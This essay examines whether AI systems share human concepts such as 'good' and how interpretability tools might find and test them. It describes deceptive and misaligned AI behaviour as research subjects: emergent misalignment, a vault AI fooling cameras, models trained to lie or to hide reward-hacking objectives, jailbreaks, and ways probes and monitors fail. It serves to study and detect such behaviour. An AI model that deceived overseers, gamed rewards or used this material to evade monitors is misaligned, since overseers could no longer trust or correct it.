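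A common reply is that an AI could learn each culture's moral code as a separate concept. People would still have to choose among the norms it learned from the world. In the discussion of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter suggests that human ideas of good may be specific to social primates and that intelligent insects living in colonies might not share them. Another replies that people understand both complete selfishness and complete altruism, although their instincts follow neither. An intelligent insect might similarly understand human kindness without wanting to be kind.

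Picking one moral code from a menu would take little information, so the harder question is who should pick. Some sceptics also doubt that the menu is finite, because moral codes could differ by small degrees, for example in how they weigh freedom against equality. Developers could use only the values that nearly everyone shares and give the AI no ranking where people disagree. This would work better for forbidding murder than for deciding how to spend a health budget.

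### "Three" and "fair"

Concepts that describe relations between things can fit the redundancy condition badly. Number is an example, since when three objects lie on a floor, no single one of them shows that there are three. Yet arithmetic is among the concepts Kulveit most expects aliens to share with us, because a mind that knows 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't need separate rules for apples, sheep and coins. If nearly all capable minds have the concept of three and it isn't a natural latent, the theory doesn't explain everything that minds share.

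Fairness raises the same difficulty. Suppose two workers each earn either £10 or £20 an hour, independently and with equal probability. Neither wage alone gives any information about whether the pay is equal. Once we know the pay is equal, we can work out each wage from the other. "Equal pay" therefore has a redundancy error of 1 bit and a mediation error of 1 bit, so it is as far from a natural latent as a yes-or-no concept of these two wages can be.

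A defender of natural abstractions can choose different observables. Two photographs of the floor from different angles each show three objects, and a payroll file and a union's complaint may each reveal unequal pay. The number of objects on that floor is then redundant, but this doesn't explain what three sheep have in common with three days. Natural latents might serve as building blocks for such concepts, as Wentworth and Lorell hope, but researchers would have to show how. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 essay, argues that the literature has too few worked examples and connects the mathematics too loosely to different kinds of concept.

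### How much a small mismatch matters

Suppose people value ten things, such as health, friendship and freedom, and an AI's concept of good includes only nine of them. In everyday life the omission might be hard to notice, because societies that do well on the nine often do well on the tenth. But an AI using this concept to allocate 100 units of resources would give none to the tenth.

How bad this is depends on whether other goods can make up for the missing one. Suppose the value of each good is the square root of the resources it receives, and the total is the sum of these values. The best way to divide 100 units among ten goods is to give each 10 units, which scores 31.6. An AI that leaves out one good would give the other nine 11.1 units each and score 30.0, only about 5 per cent less. But if the total is the product of the ten values, one missing good reduces it to zero. Some losses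 are probably more like the second case. For example, most people would see no value in a comfortable life in which nobody was conscious.

An AI could also have the right concept and still use the wrong one. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is actually bad" is one too. Human raters approve of both, so their ratings alone can't distinguish them or rule out a blend. The commenter expects this problem to be easy to solve for "diamond" and much harder for "human values".

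One way to avoid these problems is to ask less of an AI. Wentworth would first use a powerful system for hard science and engineering, which shouldn't require many concepts that depend on how people reflect on themselves. The system would still need to recognise people well enough not to hurt them, but it wouldn't need a complete account of what is good.

### Have language models learned what "good" means?

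Kulveit asks whether Claude Opus 3, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, has learned a natural concept of good or a locally convergent one, which resembles ours only under limited conditions. Kulveit doesn't know which, but the model's behaviour has led some people to believe that training can find a fairly general concept of goodness. If the concept is natural, handing more decisions to AI systems would be safer, and training them to serve narrower goals might even do damage. If it is only locally convergent, Opus 3 could behave well in nearly every ordinary situation and still differ from us when a powerful search exploits the remaining mismatch.

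In the 2026 conversation with Alfour, Dalrymple takes the more optimistic view. He thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models "grokked" the natural abstraction of good, meaning they grasped a general principle instead of just copying human values. He doesn't claim they always act on it, and he agrees models still often deceive their users. He compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in exams. Vals reports in a second conversation, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, that Dalrymple now thinks it unlikely that scaling language models up to superintelligence would kill everyone.

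Alfour replies that neither humans nor models have discovered such a concept. If they had, the concept should help answer questions about better constitutions, or about what someone with power over everyone else should do. He finds that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt.

The evidence for Dalrymple's view is hard to check. He says question-and-answer benchmarks don't measure the concept, but that people with over 1,000 hours of experience with language models can judge a new one fairly well in about two hours. He also says talking to models about the idea restored his confidence in it. Those conversations aren't independent evidence, since models learn from human moral writing and adapt to the person they're talking to. Alfour's evidence isn't decisive either, because inconsistent answers could come from a model that has the concept but applies it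 unreliably.

### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment provide more measurable evidence. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class did not become broadly misaligned. The first model therefore seems to have generalised from the apparent intention behind the code, not just from the code.

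Later experiments support the idea of a general internal feature. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by the same group, identified a direction in one misaligned model's activity. Removing it also greatly reduced misaligned behaviour in versions of the model trained on different data. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a related "toxic persona" feature and showed that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

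If models treated insecure code, bad medical advice and hostility to humans as unrelated, training on one should not produce the others. The results are therefore good evidence that these models group many kinds of bad behaviour together, much as people do.

But the shared feature might represent a type of character more than a moral concept. In Anthropic's persona selection model, a language model is like an author who can write many characters, including the AI assistant. On this account, training on sabotaged code could make a villain more likely to appear. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* likewise treats personas as a promising way to influence how models generalise. A model could easily recognise a villain and still have no settled view on questions where decent people disagree, such as abortion or how to divide a health budget.

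The experiments also can't show whether the grouping comes from the world or from human writing. Betley and colleagues produced some misalignment by training a model on number sequences that often included numbers with sinister associations such as 666. That number harms nobody, so its connection with evil must come from human culture.

The results also don't show that the grouping would survive in a much more capable system. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* points out that the training data contain no real examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model trained to become one would have to extrapolate how its character would behave. People reflecting on their own values might extrapolate differently, even if they and the character agreed about everything in the training data.

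## Could the matching concept be found in a model and shown to guide it?

Even if a model represents harm much as people do, engineers still have to find that concept inside the model and show that its behaviour depends on it. Current methods often find a signal that tracks a concept in cases people can label, but none guarantees that the signal will keep tracking it in cases they can't. Researchers can also change the signal to see whether the model's behaviour changes, but this test can mislead them if they allow too flexible a mapping between the model's internal activity and the concept.

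### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others might let a thief take it and put a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted footage would look just as good.

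To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. Engineers could therefore train an extra component, called a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. But two very different reporters would answer those cases correctly. A direct translator converts the predictor's own information about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

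| Case | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief tampers clumsily with the camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief tampers in a way nobody could detect | Safe (wrong) | Stolen | Safe |

Engineers can train only on the first three kinds of case, where the two reporters give identical answers, so more labels of the same kind won't help. If people sometimes make mistakes in labeling, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies those mistakes.

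Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels. In one, a person secretly tampers with the camera and labels the result, so that the training data includes thefts an ordinary viewer would miss. But a reporter could pass this test by simulating a very well-informed viewer who checks for every trick people know. It would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more, but the predictor might learn faster than anyone could explain what it had learned.

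They also consider penalising the human simulator for how it works:

- **Complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which may make it longer than a direct translator. But that model has a fixed size, while the translator may need to grow as the predictor's concepts become more remote from ours.
- **Computing time.** A direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. This advantage disappears if simulating a person is cheap enough, though Christiano and colleagues left open whether a clever choice of training cases could preserve it.
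- **Reliance on the finished prediction.** A human simulator needs to know what the footage will show, which the predictor works out last. But suppose a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can then tell that nobody will notice a theft before it can tell whether one will happen, so a reporter could give the wrong answer early.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, so their counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. They thought a direct translator might be more natural to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters for being sensitive to what is actually happening. If two situations produce identical footage but the diamond is safe in only one, a human simulator has to give the same answer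 in both. Sensitivity isn't enough, since a reporter could respond to some other difference, such as the weather outside. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the center's later approach, which uses the same vault example and is meant to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that someone will make it appear to stay.

### What a natural-latent theorem would add

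A theorem about natural latents would narrow down the concepts a reporter might be tracking. Suppose "the diamond is in the room" is redundant across two observables, meaning it can be recovered from either one alone. If the predictor's state mediates between those observables, the state must determine whether the diamond is there. Researchers could also ignore any signal that isn't redundant in this way.

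A proof that minds form similar compact concepts would also make a complexity penalty more promising. In the counterexample to that penalty, the predictor might represent the world only as atoms or fields, so a translator needs many layers to identify a diamond. If the predictor has its own compact concept of a diamond, the translator can be short. But a model that predicts people well probably also has a compact signal for what a viewer would believe, so the shortest reporter might still be one that reports this belief instead of the truth.

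"The diamond looks safe" can fit the theorem better than "the diamond is safe". Suppose that out of 1,000 plans, 900 keep the diamond safe, 90 lose it in full view of two cameras, and 10 lose it while fooling both cameras. Either camera alone shows whether the diamond looks safe, but leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether it is safe. Even if the predictor's state mediates exactly, the theorem then guarantees only that the state leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is safe. A state with no information about the ten hidden thefts would satisfy that bound.

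A reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* raised the related concern that the result could lead to familiar problems with deception, because it covers only latents that explain what the observables share. Engineers can choose observables that a thief is unlikely to fake together, such as the weight on the pedestal and a jeweller's inspection a week later. Christiano and colleagues also recommend independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable planner might fool them all.

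### How well probes generalise

Researchers usually look for a known concept by training a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. A linear probe multiplies each activity value by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every positive example below every negative one.

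*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) sets up a small version of the vault problem. A language model sees a secret value, 0 or 1, and is rewarded for telling it truthfully to an ally and lying about it to a rival. The true value and the answer the task calls for are opposites when the model talks to a rival but the same when it talks to an ally, so a probe trained on conversations with allies could be tracking either.

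The trained model, based on Gemma-2-9B, lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked the true values almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The information was still in the model, but the first probe's labels didn't distinguish between two concepts.

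This failure doesn't always occur. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the truth was, probes trained on conversations with allies scored 0.82 and 0.97 on conversations with rivals. But we can't tell from good results on familiar cases whether a probe will fail. In another test, two probes had perfect scores with allies, but when both were tested on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.08 and the other 0.99.

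The remedy also requires labelled examples of successful deception, which are exactly what engineers lack in the vault. The secret value appeared in the prompt, so the successful probe may only have read a stored copy of it. (It also had about twice as many training examples.)

Real concepts of truth and honesty cover a wider range of situations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on statements that were true or false by definition, fact, logic, fiction or ethics. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and also worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. A probe trained on every kind of example worked well on all of them, so the model had a general signal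 that the narrower training had not isolated.

Further training can also shift a concept so that its detector fits it less well. For two Llama models, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training, and 0.62 and 0.59 afterwards. A company that updates the model in its warehouse would therefore have to retest its harm detector. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises a similar concern about more advanced systems, which might suddenly develop new concepts that break a working translator.

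Some probes generalise well. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes remained nearly perfect. They also need little compute, so they are promising monitors for harms that developers can already illustrate with varied examples.

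### What sparse autoencoders find

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without labels for the concept, then look for features with a recognisable meaning. In principle, this could reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label, and avoid the accidental patterns that make a probe's results misleading.

So far the results have been disappointing. In the Google DeepMind experiments, no single sparse autoencoder feature could identify harmful requests, even in the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than a linear probe on new kinds of request. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe was combining many other concepts. Alternatively, the model may have the concept, but the autoencoder failed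 to find it. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion using 113 classification tasks. They tested whether adding autoencoder features as an option alongside ordinary methods would improve results. The features looked like the best choice for 14 tasks, but having them available slightly lowered the average result. On eight tasks where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, the features often generalised worse than an ordinary linear probe. One detector for the phrase "living room" partly relied on a feature that seemed to represent scientific equipment.

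Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features, so they may miss a rare concept like harm.

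Korznikov and colleagues also fixed parts of some autoencoders at or near random values and ran them on real language models. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and worked about as well for editing the model's knowledge. So a feature that looks meaningful may not be a unit the network uses, as the instability of features across repeated runs had already suggested.

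These experiments used language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so they don't rule out better results from new methods or larger models. Engineers who need a monitor today have good reason to try a linear probe first.

### Swapping a concept between runs

A probe shows that a network contains some information, but the network may not use it. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard, under which a network implements an algorithm if changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching step of the algorithm.

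*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that reads two pairs of binary digits. The network answers "yes" if the digits match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. One possible algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and then compares the two results.

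The network's first layer has four units. Unit 1 holds the first digit minus the second, or zero if that is negative. Unit 2 holds the second digit minus the first, again with negatives set to zero. Units 3 and 4 do the same for the second pair of digits. For binary inputs, the rest of the network in effect outputs "yes" if units 1 and 2 have the same total as units 3 and 4.

Suppose we think that units 1 and 2 together represent "the first pair matches". We can test this with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's activity with activity from a different input:

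1. Run the network on 0001. Only the first pair matches, so it answers "no". Units 1 and 2 are both 0.
2. Run it on 0111, where the first pair doesn't match. Units 1 and 2 are now 0 and 1.
3. Run it on 0001 again, but set units 1 and 2 to 0 and 1.
4. Compare the result with the algorithm. If its first check had come out as "doesn't match", neither pair would match and it would answer "yes". The network also answers "yes", because both totals are now 1.

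The test can also reject a wrong guess. If we thought that unit 1 alone represented the match, we would swap only unit 1. Its value is 0 in both runs, so the network would still answer "no" when the algorithm predicted "yes". Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network does what the algorithm predicts.

In a large network, a concept rarely has its own units. Researchers therefore learn a reversible function that turns a layer's activity into a new set of numbers. They swap some of those numbers and convert the result back into layer activity. Most use linear functions, which can only mix the activity values in fixed proportions.

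### When any network matches any algorithm

The choice of function partly determines what the test finds. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but never checks the second pair separately. Those two results determine whether the second pair matches, so a reversible function can turn this circuit into one that checks both pairs. Whether the circuit "has" a concept of the second pair matching therefore depends on which functions we allow.

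Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If the translation can be any reversible function, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task under this kind of test. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs.
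- At every layer, some pattern of activity can produce each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, a flexible enough function can identify the input from a layer's activity, run the algorithm itself, and choose activity that forces the network to give the right answer. The match then comes from what the function can do, so it is almost no evidence about the network.

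Sutter and colleagues found that researchers can learn such functions in practice. In one task, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after a sentence introducing Juana and Kristi. With a flexible non-linear function, models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they couldn't do the task. On a version of the matching-pairs task, an untrained network matched the algorithm more than 80 per cent of the time. With linear functions, the match on the sentence task roughly followed the model's ability and was nearly perfect only once the model had finished training.

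Any claim that a model uses a human concept therefore requires limits on the translator. The natural-latent theorems don't set these limits, because conditional entropy allows the translator to be any function.

Researchers can impose limits themselves by deciding what form the translator may take before they look for the concept. They can also check that the same method fails on an untrained network. They also need to test the translator on situations that differ meaningfully from its training data. Sutter and colleagues' flexible functions worked on new sentences unless they contained names absent from the training data.

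This leaves open how strict the limit should be. Requiring a linear translator would exclude any concept that a network represents non-linearly, and there is evidence that such concepts exist. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Geiger and colleagues think it is most useful to ask which translations help us predict what a system will do in new situations. That suits a safety case well, since a developer mainly needs to know how the model will behave in untested situations.

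### Predicting people or steering choices

A model can use a concept without having goals that depend on it. Language models have to predict what people write, and *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) draws on earlier work arguing that these models infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author. A model could therefore need an accurate concept of harm to predict a worker's complaint, but not use that concept when choosing its own actions. Wentworth and Lorell similarly distinguish a system that merely tracks "quoted human concepts" from one whose own goals depend on them.

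The vault AI is an extreme example. Its predictor has to represent the theft to predict the footage correctly, but the AI chooses plans by how good the footage will look to people, so the theft itself doesn't count against a plan.

Interventions can help to distinguish these cases. Suppose engineers find a signal for harm in the warehouse system and suppress it while the system runs:

| What changes | Likely explanation |
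|---|---|
| Its predictions about people, but not its plans | It uses the concept to predict people |
| Its plans, but not its predictions about people | The concept steers its choices, and it predicts people in some other way |
| Both | One concept does both jobs, or the system plans around people's reactions |
| Neither | It doesn't use the signal, or another part of the network takes over |

When both change, engineers need a further test. The system might avoid hurting people only because it expects a supervisor to object. Suppressing the signal would then change its plans by changing the reaction it predicts. To rule this out, engineers could repeat the test on plans whose effects the system expects nobody to discover. If harm still affects its choices there, the concept probably guides them directly.

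Ying and colleagues found that the best signal for detecting a concept may not be the best for changing behaviour. They shifted a model's activity along different truth-related directions while it answered questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers than in incorrect ones. The general direction, which detected truth across every kind of statement, slightly worsened the model's performance. The model may therefore represent truth in general without using that representation to decide what to say. This would not matter for a monitor, but anyone aiming a system's search at a concept would need the signal that affects the system's choices.

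### Looking for a hidden objective

Auditing experiments test whether investigators can discover what a model is pursuing without being told. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit systematic biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams of people then investigated the model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods from the experiment later informed audits of Anthropic's commercial models.

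The replication trained a public model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have the same objective. The model applied the objective beyond its training examples, and attempts to expose the objective through prompts alone failed, which suggests that investigators may need more than ordinary conversation. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that AI agents could also uncover the hidden goal in the original experiment.

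Finding out which kinds of access help most requires more than one model, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model with different tools and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

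| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus an assistant model that writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus steering the target's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed the internals helped with some models, mainly those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. For these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

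Even when a tool could produce a useful clue, the investigator sometimes used the tool too little, couldn't separate the clue from noise, or failed to turn it into a guess. A more capable investigator might therefore learn more from the same internal signals.

Many of the planted behaviours also show up in ordinary conversation, which favours tools that work by talking to the model. These tools would find it harder to expose a model that shared our concept of harm but ignored it only in rare situations. Investigators would then have more need for a reliable internal signal, but because the situations are rare, it would be harder to collect the examples needed to train a probe for it.
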